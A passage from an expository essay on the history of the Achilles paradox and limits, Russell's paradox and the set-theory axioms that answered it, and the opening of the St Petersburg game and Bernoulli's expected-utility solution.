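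On this account, to move is simply to be in different places at different times. The French philosopher Henri Bergson thought this absurd because it builds movement out of "immobilities". The speeds this definition gives are not in doubt, but he questioned whether it captures what motion is.

### What limits leave open

We can calculate how long Achilles takes using limits, but they don't settle whether anyone can complete infinitely many tasks. Bertrand Russell thought that someone could, by doing one task in half a minute, the next in a quarter of a minute, and so on. In 1954, the philosopher James Thomson objected with the example of a lamp that is on for half a minute, off for a quarter, on for an eighth, and so on. After one minute, the lamp must be either on or off. Thomson argued that it could be neither, because each time it was switched on it was then switched off, and each time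 it was switched off it was then switched on. He concluded that completing infinitely many tasks is logically impossible.

Paul Benacerraf replied in 1962 that Thomson's description determines the lamp's state at every moment before the minute is up, but not at the end, when the lamp could be on or off without contradicting the description. If we write 1 for on and 0 for off, the successive states are 1, 0, 1, 0, and so on, which are the partial sums of 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + …. This sequence has no limit, even though the switching times converge to the end of the minute.

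Unlike the states of the lamp, the positions Achilles reaches have a limit, which is 1000/9 metres. If his motion is continuous, he must be there when 100/9 seconds have passed. Continuity is a further assumption that is hard to doubt for a runner but has no counterpart for the lamp.

Benacerraf refuted Thomson's argument without proving that such a series of tasks is possible. He suggested that the answer depends on what we mean by completing a task. If every task must take at least some fixed minimum time, infinitely many of them would take forever, and Russell was wrong. Adolf Grünbaum, who defended the modern solution to Zeno's paradoxes in detail, objected that ordinary usage should not decide the question. Achilles, in any case, does not have to treat each stage of his run as a separate task, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a possible run in which he rests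 briefly after every stage and still finishes in a finite time.

Mathematics does not guarantee that actual stretches of time and space add up like the numbers in a convergent series. The philosopher Wesley Salmon compared this with mixing alcohol and water, where the mixture takes up less room than the two volumes added together. Physics gives us good reason to treat space and time as continuous, but some theories of quantum gravity may not. If there were a shortest possible distance, Achilles would have only finitely many stages to run, so the argument would fail at its first step. Its premise about infinitely many intervals would still be false.

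### Aristotle and the Greek geometers

None of this shows that Zeno led anyone to the theory of limits. Aristotle gave the first well-documented reply to him, and it did not involve summing a series.

Aristotle first pointed out that time can be divided in the same way as distance. In the race above, the second stage is a tenth as long as the first and takes a tenth of the time. The historian of philosophy Barbara Sattler argues that matching distances with times was a major advance in the understanding of motion. But Aristotle realised that the difficulty remained, because the time of the run also has infinitely many parts.

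Aristotle answered Zeno by distinguishing between a potential and an actual infinity, though he could have answered that the parts of Achilles' run have a finite sum. A continuous run is potentially infinite, because we can always divide it further. For its parts to be actually distinct, he thought, the runner would have to mark them off, such as by stopping after each one. Nobody could finish infinitely many separate runs, but Achilles only has to make one continuous run.

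Aristotle's answer explains why Achilles need not treat the stages as tasks, but not why their total duration is finite. The series 1 + 1 + 1 + … is also potentially infinite, and its sum grows without limit. Nevertheless, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Aristotle's answer satisfied nearly all scholars for 1,500 years. Anyone who accepted it had no reason to develop a theory of infinite sums to answer Zeno.

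The historian Thomas Heath thought that Zeno's arguments led Greek geometers to keep the infinite out of their proofs. On his account, they saw that the arguments ruled out infinitely small quantities, and from then on they used only finite magnitudes, which they could make as large or as small as they pleased.

Archimedes' work on the parabola fits Heath's description of how the geometers reasoned. Archimedes wanted the area *A* between a parabola and a straight line cutting across it. He drew the largest triangle that fits inside, with area *T*, and then filled the gaps with smaller triangles. Each new round of triangles had a quarter of the total area of the round before. As Burn, in *Towards a Definition of Limit*, sets it out in modern notation, Archimedes knew that

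*T* + *T*/4 + *T*/16 + … + *T*/4ⁿ = (4/3)*T* − (1/3)(*T*/4ⁿ).

This is the same kind of formula as the one for Achilles, with a ratio of 1/4 instead of 1/10. Archimedes used only finite sums to show that *A* can be neither larger nor smaller than (4/3)*T*, and he did not claim that the endless series adds up to this value. If *A* were larger, enough triangles would cover more than (4/3)*T*, which the formula rules out. If *A* were smaller, enough triangles would cover more than *A*, which is impossible because they all lie inside it.

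Zeno's influence on this caution is less clear. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls Heath's view a minority position and quotes the classicist Gregory Vlastos, who found nothing in the surviving sources to connect any development in Greek mathematics with Zeno. Few sources survive, so this lack of evidence is not conclusive. But geometers who wanted to prove everything from stated assumptions would have had good reason to avoid infinite sums even without Zeno.

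The evidence that Zeno influenced Greek physics is better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on Zeno links him to Anaxagoras, who accepted that bodies are endlessly divisible, and to the early atomists, who denied it. It also says that his arguments helped to form Aristotle's theory of continuous motion. These thinkers asked what bodies and motions are made of, a question much closer to Zeno's subject than the area of a parabola is.

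### Gregory of Saint-Vincent

Gregory of Saint-Vincent, a Jesuit mathematician from Bruges, published his *Opus geometricum* in Antwerp in 1647. Dhombres (1993), in *Las progresiones infinitas*, writes that everyone credits him with the first mathematical solution of the Achilles paradox. He had the necessary concept, which he called the terminus of a progression. A progression never reaches its terminus, however far one continues it, but can come closer to it than any given interval.

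His terminus was a point on a line. To construct it, he drew an upright at the start of each of the first two intervals, with a height proportional to that interval's length. A straight line through the tops of the uprights meets the original line at the terminus.

We can apply the construction to Achilles. His first two stages are 100 and 10 metres long, so we put an upright 100 units high at his starting point and one 10 units high at the 100 metre mark. The line through their tops falls 90 units over the first 100 metres. It falls the remaining 10 units over the next 100/9 metres and reaches the ground at 1000/9 metres, where Achilles catches the tortoise.

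Saint-Vincent seems to have found the terminus in Euclid rather than devised it to answer Zeno, so it is not strong evidence that the paradox led to limits. Dhombres reports that a phrase about always repeating the same step, which occurs especially in Book X of the *Elements*, caught Saint-Vincent's attention. Euclid proved there that if we take away more than half of a magnitude, then more than half of what is left, and so on, the remainder eventually becomes smaller than any magnitude we choose. Saint-Vincent admitted that the phrase troubled him. He proved a version of Euclid's result for any fixed proportion, which covers both Archimedes' quarters and Achilles' tenths.

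The rest of the book also suggests that Saint-Vincent developed the terminus for geometry and then applied it to Zeno's paradox. He worked out the book's main results between 1617 and 1625, and most of it concerns circles, ellipses, parabolas and hyperbolas. In the last part, he claims that he can construct a square equal in area to a circle, which is impossible with ruler and compass. Burn traces the terminus back to Archimedes' work on areas and doesn't mention Zeno.

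Other mathematicians of the period reached similar ideas from problems about areas. In 1656, John Wallis compared a square with a quarter of a circle, using upper and lower bounds whose difference "becomes less than any assignable quantity". The Scottish mathematician James Gregory, who is no relation of Saint-Vincent, published another method in 1667. Bascelli, Błaszczyk and colleagues (2016), in *Gregory’s Sixth Operation*, describe how he trapped the area of a circle between polygons inside and outside it. If *I* is the area of an inner polygon and *C* the area of the outer one, his rules for the next pair, which have twice as many sides, are

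*I*′ = √(*CI*) and *C*′ = 2*CI*′/(*C* + *I*′).

For a circle of radius 1, the inscribed and circumscribed squares have areas 2 and 4. The octagons have areas of about 2.83 and 3.31, and the 16-sided polygons about 3.06 and 3.18. James Gregory called the value that both areas approach the "termination" of the series, and he regarded finding it as a new operation alongside addition, subtraction, multiplication, division and the extraction of roots.

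Florian Cajori's 1915 history of Zeno's arguments on motion nevertheless has the subtitle *Phases in the Development of the Theory of Limits*. Some works did discuss the two subjects together, most clearly Saint-Vincent's book. But the work on areas suggests that mathematicians who knew about the paradoxes still got their ideas about limits from problems that Zeno never discussed.

### Berkeley and Cauchy

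The invention of the calculus in the late seventeenth century created a more urgent need for limits. Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz could find rates of change that earlier methods could not handle, but neither could say clearly what the infinitely small quantities in their calculations were. To find how fast *x*² changes, for instance, one increases *x* by an infinitely small amount *dx* and divides the change in *x*² by *dx*:

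((*x* + *dx*)² − *x*²)/*dx* = 2*x* + *dx*

One then drops the last *dx* and gives the answer as 2*x*. The division requires that *dx* is not zero, but dropping it treats it as zero. The philosopher George Berkeley attacked this kind of reasoning in *The Analyst* in 1734 and mocked quantities like *dx* as "ghosts of departed quantities".

His objection resembles the one to De Morgan's proof, except that the calculus gave correct and useful answers. Limits keep the answer and remove the inconsistency. If *h* is an ordinary nonzero number, the same calculation gives 2*x* + *h*, whose limit as *h* approaches zero is 2*x*.

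Cauchy showed in 1821 how to obtain the main theorems of the calculus from limits, but he did not yet have the definition given above. Burn notes that people often attribute it to Cauchy, though it did not appear in print until the time of Weierstrass, later in the century. Cauchy also still referred to infinitely small changes, as in his definition of a continuous function. Weierstrass removed them by stating the conditions entirely in terms of ordinary numbers such as ε.

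Zeno's paradoxes are an unlikely cause of this reform. Mathematicians had known them for more than two thousand years, but the systematic theory of limits appeared within about 150 years of the calculus. The theory also met a need that the calculus had created, because people already using rates of change and infinite series in physics wanted to know when their methods were reliable. Berkeley is a more plausible influence, because he identified the inconsistency that limits later removed. But his book appeared nearly ninety years before Cauchy's, so his criticism alone cannot explain the timing.

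Reference works differ on how much credit Zeno deserves. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy says he played a significant role in causing people to revise their concepts of infinity and motion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explicitly makes no particular claim about his influence on the history of mathematics, which seems wiser for the theory of limits. Berkeley's objection resembles the Arrow, since both concern what happens when a distance and a time shrink to nothing together, but this is not evidence that he got it from Zeno.

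Zeno may have delayed the mathematics of motion. In 1958, the classicist G. E. L. Owen argued that Zeno had led Aristotle to deny that anything moves at an instant. This made it harder to think about a body whose speed changes from one instant to the next, as the modern concept of acceleration requires. Other commentators think this is a little unfair to Zeno, since Aristotle might have reached the same view without him.

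### Answering the four questions

People probably relied on the faulty premise outside the Achilles argument too. Quine thought it was generally assumed in Zeno's day, and Zeno apparently used a version of it in his argument about the parts of a body. Aristotle also took the problem of infinitely many parts of time seriously enough to look for a second answer. Greek geometers are a partial exception, because they avoided adding endless series and so had few results to recheck. The error seems to have done more damage in philosophy than in mathematics.

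The argument is persuasive because its premise, that an endless series of intervals must take forever, is true whenever all the intervals are longer than some fixed length, as days are. It fails only when the intervals shrink quickly enough, and nobody has everyday experience of completing such a series. Imagining the race reinforces the error, since picturing the hundredth stage takes about as long as picturing the first.

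The concept of a limit, which repaired this error, also gives areas, velocities and the rules of calculus. It distinguishes the race that Achilles wins from the one in which he never catches up. It also let mathematicians state the extra condition that Cauchy's theorem about sums needs when *x* takes only real values.

Zeno's arguments prompted Aristotle to distinguish potential from actual infinity, and that distinction shaped discussions of the infinite until the nineteenth century. But mathematicians developed limits mainly to find areas and to make the calculus consistent, rather than to answer Zeno. Saint-Vincent's solution is the closest link between limits and the Achilles paradox, though he appears to have started from Euclid.

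## Russell's paradox and the existence of sets

Russell's paradox depends on an assumption about which sets exist. A set is a collection that we treat as a single object, and the things in it are its members. Mathematicians write *x* ∈ *y* for "*x* is a member of *y*" and *x* ∉ *y* for "*x* is not a member of *y*". Logicians around 1900 usually said "class" instead of "set".

The usual way to specify a set is to state a condition for membership, such as being a prime number. Unrestricted comprehension is the principle that every condition determines a set, meaning that for any condition φ there is a set *y* such that, for every *x*, *x* ∈ *y* if and only if *x* meets φ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Russell's Paradox* points out that, on this principle, even a contradictory condition, such as being a teacup and not a teacup, determines a set, the empty set.

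Some sets seem to be members of themselves. Quine gives the example of the class of all classes with more than five members, which itself has more than five members. The set of all elephants is not a member of itself, because it is not an elephant. The paradox comes from applying comprehension to the condition "is not a member of itself". In the table, *x* stands for any set.

| Line | Claim | Reason |
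|---|---|---|
| 1 | For every condition, there is a set of exactly those sets that meet it | comprehension |
| 2 | There is a set *R* such that, for every *x*, *x* ∈ *R* if and only if *x* ∉ *x* | line 1, with the condition *x* ∉ *x* |
| 3 | *R* ∈ *R* if and only if *R* ∉ *R* | line 2, with *R* for *x* |
| 4 | *R* ∉ *R* | if *R* ∈ *R*, then *R* ∉ *R* by line 3, which is a contradiction |
| 5 | *R* ∈ *R* | lines 3 and 4 |

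Lines 4 and 5 contradict each other. The derivation never assumes that *R* either is or is not a member of itself, so it also works for intuitionists, who reject the general principle that every statement is either true or false. Everything after line 1 is elementary logic, so anyone who keeps that logic must give up comprehension.

Bertrand Russell discovered the paradox in 1901 while studying Cantor's proof that every set has more subsets than members. For example, we can pair each member of {1, 2, 3} with a subset: 1 with {1, 2}, 2 with {3}, and 3 with {1, 3}. Only 2 is missing from its own subset, and the set containing only 2, {2}, is not in the pairing. We can find a missing subset in the same way for any other pairing, including pairings of infinite sets. Let *D* be the set of members that are not in the subset paired with them. If some member were paired with *D*, it would be in *D*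 if and only if it was not.

Russell believed that there was a set of everything. Its subsets would all be among its members, so one could apparently pair every subset with a member by pairing it with itself. *D* is then the set of all sets that are not members of themselves. Russell found his paradox by applying Cantor's theorem to this set of everything, which he had assumed to exist.

### Frege's Basic Law V

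Gottlob Frege had spent more than twenty years trying to derive arithmetic from logic alone. He defined numbers as classes of classes, so he needed a law of logic that would supply the classes. In the first volume of his *Basic Laws of Arithmetic* (1893), that was Basic Law V, which concerns extensions. The extension of a concept is the class of things it applies to. The law is:

The extension of *F* is identical to the extension of *G* if and only if *F* and *G* apply to exactly the same things.

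For example, "even prime number" and "positive square root of 4" both apply only to 2, so they have the same extension. The law seems harmless as a rule for when two classes are identical, but Frege's system also assumes that every concept has an extension.

Comprehension follows from Law V and Frege's definition of membership. He counted *x* as a member of *y* if *y* is the extension of some concept that applies to *x*. So if *F* applies to *x*, then *x* is a member of *F*'s extension. Conversely, suppose *x* is a member of *F*'s extension. Then some concept *G* applies to *x* and has the same extension as *F*. By Law V, *F* and *G* apply to the same things, so *F* applies to *x*. Every concept therefore has a class of exactly the things it applies to. The paradox arises from the concept of being the extension of some concept that does not apply to that extension.

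Counting also shows the mistake. Law V requires concepts that apply to different things to have different extensions, and Frege held that extensions are themselves objects. If there were only three objects, a concept could apply to them in 2³ = 8 different ways, so the law would require eight extensions, which is more than the number of objects. By Cantor's theorem, infinitely many objects would not be enough either.

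Hamkins (2023), in *Fregean abstraction in Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory*, proves a weaker version of Frege's Basic Law V in standard set theory, restricted to classes definable in the theory's language. Frege's own law covered every concept, including those whose definitions refer to all concepts, such as the one that produces the paradox.

### Russell's letter and Frege's repair

*BR to Gottlob Frege, 16 June 1902* (Russell, 1902) is mostly praise. Russell agreed with Frege on all essentials and had found a difficulty at just one point, the predicate "to be a predicate that cannot be predicated of itself", which leads to a contradiction whether or not one applies it to itself. He stated the version about classes in one sentence and then concluded that some definable collections do not form a totality. In a postscript, he wrote the contradiction in the notation of the Italian mathematician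 Giuseppe Peano and complained that Peano had not answered his letter about it.

Bell (1983), in *Russell's correspondence with Frege*, argues that Russell's letter did not show Frege a contradiction in his system, contrary to what writers often say. Russell cited a page in Frege's first book on logic, from 1879, which does not use classes and in which the paradox does not arise. His version about predicates could not be stated in Frege's logic either, because an ordinary predicate there applies only to objects and so cannot apply to itself. Frege found the version that does arise in the *Basic Laws* and traced it to Law V. He replied on 22 June, according to the archive entry for his letter, BRACERS's *Record Detail for 76734* (2003). MacTutor's *16th June* quotes him describing his reaction as "the greatest surprise and, I would almost say, consternation".

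The second volume of the *Basic Laws* was already at the printer, so Frege added an afterword. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Zermelo’s Axiomatization of Set Theory* (2013) quotes his admission that he had never found Law V as obvious as his other laws. He had kept it because he knew of no substitute.

Frege proposed weakening the law so that two concepts would have the same extension if and only if they applied to the same things, ignoring those extensions themselves. An extension would then contain exactly the things its concept applies to, except perhaps itself. This blocks the derivation at line 3, where *R* replaces *x*. Frege thought the proofs he had already printed would need only minor changes.

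The repair failed because, as the Polish logician Stanisław Leśniewski proved in 1938, the revised system implies that *a* = *b* for any *a* and *b*. The system is therefore consistent only if there is at most one object, but arithmetic needs at least 0 and 1. Besler, Miszczyński and Sitek first published his manuscript of the proof in *Frege's Way Out* (2024). The *Translators' Introduction* (2013) to the English edition of the *Basic Laws* suggests that Frege noticed the problem some time after 1906. *The Ins and Outs of Frege's Way Out* (2006) objects that interpreters have distorted the revised system by rewriting it in ordinary predicate logic. But Frege never published a planned continuation of the *Basic Laws*, and late in life he gave up trying to base arithmetic on logic.

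Frege may have conceded more than he needed to. The *Translators’ Introduction* explains that he made essential use of Law V only to prove what logicians now call Hume's Principle, which says that the number of *F*s equals the number of *G*s if and only if they can be paired off exactly. A waiter who sees one knife beside each plate knows that there are as many knives as plates without counting either. The basic laws of arithmetic follow from Hume's Principle without Law V. Frege had considered the principle as a foundation and rejected it because it does not settle whether Julius Caesar is the number two. Logicians still dispute whether the principle is a law of logic. The paradox therefore refuted Frege's account of what numbers are, but most of his proofs about them survived.

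### Russell's types

Russell and the German mathematician Ernst Zermelo each published a solution in 1908. Russell had been working on his since 1902, when he sent Frege an early version. Russell's solution divides objects into types. Individuals such as people have the lowest type, classes of individuals have the next, classes of those classes the next, and so on. The formula *x* ∈ *y* is meaningful only if *y* is exactly one type above *x*. The formula *x* ∉ *x* is therefore meaningless, which rules out line 2 of the derivation.

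Frege objected that numbers would need a new definition for each type. For instance, if 2 is the class of all pairs, then pairs of individuals give one number 2 and pairs of classes give another. Russell also found a similar contradiction about propositions that his early theory did not prevent.

Russell's 1908 theory sorts conditions by what they generalise about. He justified this with what he called the vicious-circle principle: "Whatever involves all of a collection must not be one of the collection". He held that one must fix what a condition can apply to before defining the condition, so the condition cannot apply to anything that presupposes it. A class presupposes the condition that defines it, so the condition cannot apply to the class.

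Russell's principle seems too strict for things that exist independently of how we describe them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Quine's comparison with using average Yale scores to pick out the most typical man at Yale. His own scores count towards those averages, but the description is clear. The principle is easier to accept for anyone who thinks that defining a class brings it into existence.

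### Zermelo's separation axiom

Zermelo replaced comprehension with the separation axiom, which only picks out subsets of a set we already have. For any set *A* and any definite property, there is a set of exactly those members of *A* that have the property. For example, we can use the axiom to form the set of primes from the set of whole numbers, but not from the condition of being prime alone.

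Separation only selects members from existing sets, so Zermelo needed other axioms to supply those sets. The power set axiom collects all the subsets of a set into another set. The axiom of infinity provides an infinite set. For any set of non-empty sets that do not overlap, the axiom of choice provides a set with exactly one member from each.

When we rerun Russell's derivation with separation, we start from an arbitrary set *M*:

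| Line | Claim | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | There is a set *M*₀ such that, for every *x*, *x* ∈ *M*₀ if and only if *x* ∈ *M* and *x* ∉ *x* | separation |
| 2 | *M*₀ ∈ *M*₀ if and only if *M*₀ ∈ *M* and *M*₀ ∉ *M*₀ | line 1, with *M*₀ for *x* |
| 3 | If *M*₀ ∈ *M*, then *M*₀ ∈ *M*₀ if and only if *M*₀ ∉ *M*₀ | line 2 |
| 4 | *M*₀ ∉ *M* | line 3, since the consequence is contradictory |
| 5 | No set contains every set | line 4, since *M* could be any set |

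If *M* contains only the empty set, for example, *M*₀ is *M*, which is not in *M*. There is no contradiction, because we can now reject the supposition that *M*₀ belongs to *M*. The argument becomes a reductio of the claim that some set contains every set, which makes it a veridical paradox in Quine's terms, like the barber paradox.

Zermelo admitted that he could not prove his axioms consistent, and claimed only that the known contradictions disappeared. He was also vague about which properties were "definite". Hermann Weyl in 1910 and Thoralf Skolem in 1922 proposed, in effect, that a definite property is one we can express with membership, identity and the basic vocabulary of logic. Henri Poincaré, whose worry was more general, compared Zermelo's given set to a wall that kept out intruders, and complained that Zermelo had not checked for any already inside.

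### Sets in stages

Separation blocks the paradox but does not explain why some conditions fail to determine a set. Many set theorists now explain this by imagining that sets form in stages. At each stage, we form every set whose members come from earlier stages. At the first stage, nothing is available, so we can form only the empty set. At the second, we have the empty set and the set whose only member is the empty set. The third stage gives four sets in total, the fourth 16, and the fifth 65,536. After all the finite stages, there is another that can use everything formed so far, and there is no last stage.

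A set can form only after its members, so no set is a member of itself. *R* would then have to contain every set, but there is no stage at which every set is already available, so *R* never forms. The picture also supports separation, because if *A* forms at some stage, all its members were available before that stage, so any selection from them also forms by that stage.

Forming sets in stages is a metaphor, since nobody thinks sets come into existence one after another in time. The picture also does not determine how far the stages go. Russell similarly complained in 1907 that theories limiting the size of sets did not specify how large was too large. Later axioms only partly settle this.

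Zermelo described a hierarchy of this kind in 1930, more than twenty years after he published the separation axiom, the repair it explains. The philosopher George Boolos gave a well-known account of the hierarchy in 1971.

### Rival repairs

Zermelo's axioms, with later additions, are now standard. But the contradiction shows only that unrestricted comprehension is false, and there are many ways to replace it.

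| System | How it blocks the paradox | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Russell's types, 1908 | *x* ∉ *x* is meaningless | Each type has its own numbers |
| Zermelo's axioms, 1908 | A condition can only select from an existing set | There is no set of all sets, and existence needs several separate axioms |
| John von Neumann's system, 1925 | *R* is a class, but it cannot be a member of anything | Some collections cannot belong to further collections |
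| Quine's "New Foundations", 1937 | Comprehension applies only to conditions that pass a test resembling Russell's types | There is a set of everything, but the axiom of choice is false |

The simplest repair would be to restrict comprehension to conditions that don't mention membership. Quine notes that this would be acceptable in most branches of mathematics, because they use classes only incidentally. But it would invalidate Cantor's proof that a set has more subsets than members, since the definition of *D* mentions membership.

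Quine points out that some conditions are harmless separately but produce a contradiction when we assume that all of them determine classes, so we can't just remove each condition that leads to a contradiction and keep the rest. Someone choosing a system must decide what to keep, and people who care about different parts of mathematics can reasonably choose differently. Quine thought every remaining system unnatural, because the natural one is the unrestricted version that the paradox refutes.

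Dialetheists, who believe that some contradictions are true, would keep unrestricted comprehension. Graham Priest, the best-known defender of the view, accepts that *R* both is and is not a member of itself. This preserves the ordinary idea that any condition determines a set, and it allows a set of all sets without types or other restrictions. Dialetheists use a paraconsistent logic, in which a contradiction does not prove everything, but they must weaken it further because of Haskell Curry's paradox. Take any claim *B*, and let *C* be the set of all *x* such that if *x* ∈ *x*, then *B*. It follows that if *C* ∈ *C*, then if *C* ∈ *C*, then *B*. Most logics let us drop the repeated condition and conclude that if *C* ∈ *C*, then *B*. But this is the condition for membership in *C*, so *C* ∈ *C*, and *B* follows. Dialetheists therefore refuse to drop the repeated condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia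 of Philosophy objects that comprehension then keeps its wording but not its original meaning, since the logical words in it have changed. A dialetheist can reply that every repair changes something people had trusted, and that the liar paradox gives an independent reason to change the logic. Zach Weber has also shown that much of Cantor's theory of infinite numbers can survive in such a system.

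### Whether the paradox led to the axioms

In 1978, the historian Gregory Moore argued that Zermelo wrote his axioms mainly to defend a proof he had published in 1904 and the axiom of choice on which it depended. The usual account is that Russell's paradox caused a crisis and Zermelo wrote the axioms to end it.

That proof concerned well-orderings. A set is well-ordered if every non-empty part of it has a first member. The whole numbers from 1 upwards are well-ordered in their usual order, but the real numbers are not, since there is no smallest real number greater than 0. Cantor thought one could well-order any set by rearranging its members, and his theory of infinite sizes depended on this. In 1900, David Hilbert raised the question of well-ordering the real numbers in the first problem on his list of unsolved problems.

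Zermelo proved that every set has a well-ordering by assuming that one can choose a member from each of its non-empty subsets at once. The proof caused an outcry. Émile Borel objected that Zermelo gave no rule for making the choices. Peano objected that the assumption did not follow from his own principles of logic. Zermelo replied that mathematicians already used the assumption without hesitation and could not solve important problems without it.

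The dates of Zermelo's papers support Moore. In 1908, Zermelo published a new three-page proof of the theorem, followed by seventeen pages of replies to critics. This paper already contains the axioms of separation, power set and choice. He submitted the paper with the full list of axioms two weeks after submitting this one.

Zermelo had noticed a contradiction similar to Russell's by 1902, and possibly some years earlier. If it had alarmed him, we might expect him to have published a repair sooner. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that everyone except Russell thought such arguments unimportant until they saw the effect on Frege's system.

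Russell's paradox did not alarm Cantor, who already knew that some collections could not be sets. One example is the collection of all ordinal numbers, which count the positions in well-ordered sets. If this collection were a set, it would have its own ordinal number, which would have to be both in the collection and greater than everything in it. In letters to Hilbert and Richard Dedekind in the late 1890s, Cantor concluded that such collections were too large to be sets. He called them "inconsistent totalities" and tried to state which sets one could safely assume. He had therefore already rejected unrestricted comprehension, though he did not publish axioms to replace it.

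There is good evidence, however, that Zermelo wanted to avoid the paradoxes. In the introduction to his axioms, he wrote that we can no longer assume that every definable notion has a set as its extension. He said that the new principles must be narrow enough "to exclude all contradictions" but wide enough to keep everything valuable in the theory. He then proved that no set contains everything, and remarked that this disposed of Russell's antinomy. An introduction can make an author's motives look tidier than they were, but it is hard to explain why he chose separation if he wasn't trying to avoid the paradoxes. If comprehension had been consistent, he would not have needed a separate axiom for each way of forming sets.

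The two motives also overlap. Some critics of the 1904 proof complained that Zermelo's way of handling sets was close to the reasoning that led to the contradiction about ordinals. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they had a point, because he had not said which sets he was assuming to exist. So to defend the theorem, he had to show that his methods did not produce paradoxes. Moore may well be right that the controversy explains why Zermelo wrote the axioms when he did, but the paradoxes help explain what the axioms contain.

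A third influence was Hilbert, whose circle Zermelo belonged to. Hilbert wanted every mature mathematical theory to have explicit axioms and a proof of their consistency, and had already given axioms for geometry. He might have encouraged someone to axiomatize set theory even if Russell had never written to Frege.

The paradox had a much clearer effect on Russell. He added an appendix on types to his *Principles of Mathematics* (1903) and spent the following years trying and rejecting other solutions. In April 1904, he and Alfred North Whitehead briefly and mistakenly thought they had solved it, during what he called "a happy hour". Russell found Cantor's solution too indefinite, and he had no theorem about well-ordering to protect.

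Frege's case is also clear, though the paradox's effect was mostly destructive. Bell describes him as a broken man who produced almost no work for seven years. This seems exaggerated, since the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frege's Logic After the Paradox* notes that he kept writing about logic and teaching it. But he gave up his main project because he could not repair Law V.

### The four questions for Russell's paradox

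Mathematicians also relied on comprehension outside the paradox. Quine says they used it tacitly at almost every point where they used classes, and Frege thought he was only making explicit a step that others already took. The error was therefore shared, although Cantor had avoided it. Most mathematics that used classes needed no correction, because its conditions selected from numbers, points or functions that already formed a set. Frege's system needed much more repair because he wanted a single law to cover every concept.

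Comprehension is persuasive partly because we usually state a condition with some background set in mind, and separation then gives the set we expected. We seldom mention the background set, so it is easy to overlook. On the stage picture, the condition of not being a member of oneself fails to determine a set because the things that meet it never all become available at once. Von Neumann would explain the paradox differently, since he thought that *R* exists but cannot belong to anything. The diagnosis of Russell's paradox is therefore less settled than that of the Achilles paradox.

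The theories developed to avoid Russell's paradox have many other uses. Zermelo's axioms and their extensions provide a common foundation for most of mathematics. Using them, Kurt Gödel and Paul Cohen showed between them that the axiom of choice can be neither proved nor refuted from the other standard axioms. Alonzo Church's 1940 version of type theory has been useful well outside the foundations of mathematics.

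Russell's paradox led directly to his theory of types, so it contributed more to that theory than Zeno's paradoxes did to limits. It was only partly responsible for Zermelo's axioms, which most mathematicians use. Hilbert's programme and the dispute about well-ordering gave Zermelo other reasons to write them, and Cantor had already seen that some collections could not be sets.

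## The St Petersburg game and Maxwell's demon

Nearly all logicians agree that unrestricted comprehension was the false premise in Russell's paradox, though they disagree about what should replace it. With the St Petersburg game and Maxwell's demon, people rejected the conclusion long before they found the mistake. In both cases, many experts accepted a diagnosis for decades that turned out to be incomplete or, in its critics' view, wrong.

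### A game with an infinite expected value

The expected value of a gamble is the average of its possible payoffs, weighted by their probabilities. If it pays *x*₁ with probability *p*₁, *x*₂ with probability *p*₂, and so on, its expected value is *p*₁*x*₁ + *p*₂*x*₂ + …. For example, a ticket that pays 10 ducats with probability 1/4, and otherwise nothing, has an expected value of 2.5 ducats. Someone who buys many such tickets will win about 2.5 ducats per ticket, so that seems a fair price. Mathematicians in the early eighteenth century generally accepted expected value as the measure of any risk.

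In 1713, the Swiss mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli sent his French colleague Pierre Rémond de Montmort a troublesome problem about a game played with a die. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox*, Montmort replied that such problems were not difficult, but he never did the calculation. In 1728, Gabriel Cramer of Geneva replaced the die with a coin.

In the modern version, a player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, and wins 2ⁿ units of money if the first head comes on toss *n*. The probability of that is 1/2ⁿ, so the expected value is

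(1/2 × 2) + (1/4 × 4) + (1/8 × 8) + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

The first *n* terms add up to *n*, so the partial sums eventually exceed any number. If a gamble is worth its expected value, the player should be willing to pay any price, even a million units. But the player has a 3/4 chance of winning no more than 4 units. To win back a million, the player needs the first 19 tosses to be tails, which has a probability of 1 in 524,288. Every possible prize is finite, so the player always wins less than the game was supposedly worth.

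### Bernoulli's repair

Nicolaus's cousin Daniel Bernoulli published his answer in 1738 in the journal of the St Petersburg academy, which gave the game its name. In the English translation, *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* (1954), he starts with a poor man who has a lottery ticket that is equally likely to pay nothing or 20,000 ducats. Its expected value is 10,000 ducats, but he would be wise to sell it for 9,000, and a rich man would be wise to buy it at that price. Bernoulli concluded that the old rule should be discarded, because the same sum matters more to a poor person than to a rich one.

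He proposed averaging the utility of the payoffs, meaning how much each is worth to the person who gets it. If *u*(*x*) is the utility of *x*, the expected utility of a gamble is

*p*₁*u*(*x*₁) + *p*₂*u*(*x*₂) + …

This is the quantity that, according to the coherence argument, advanced AI will maximise.

Bernoulli assumed that the utility of a small gain is inversely proportional to the wealth a person already has. If wealth *x* grows by a tiny amount *dx*, utility grows by *b* *dx*/*x*, where *b* is a constant. Utility is therefore proportional to the logarithm of wealth, so every doubling of wealth adds the same amount of utility, whether from 100 ducats to 200 or from 1,000 to 2,000.

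In the simplest case, we ignore the player's prior wealth. We can use logarithms to base 2, because a different base would only multiply every utility by the same number. The utility of 2ⁿ units is then *n*, and the expected utility of the game is

1/2 + 2/4 + 3/8 + 4/16 + …

To find the sum, we split 2/4 into two quarters, 3/8 into three eighths, and so on, and regroup the pieces:

(1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …) + (1/4 + 1/8 + …) + (1/8 + …) + … = 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2

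A sum of 4 units also has a utility of 2, since 2² = 4. The game is therefore worth 4 units.

Prior wealth raises the game's value to a player but doesn't make it infinite. In Bernoulli's version, the prizes are half as large, starting at 1 ducat. He calculated that the game is worth 2 ducats to someone with nothing, about 3 to someone with 10 ducats, and about 6 to someone with 1,000.

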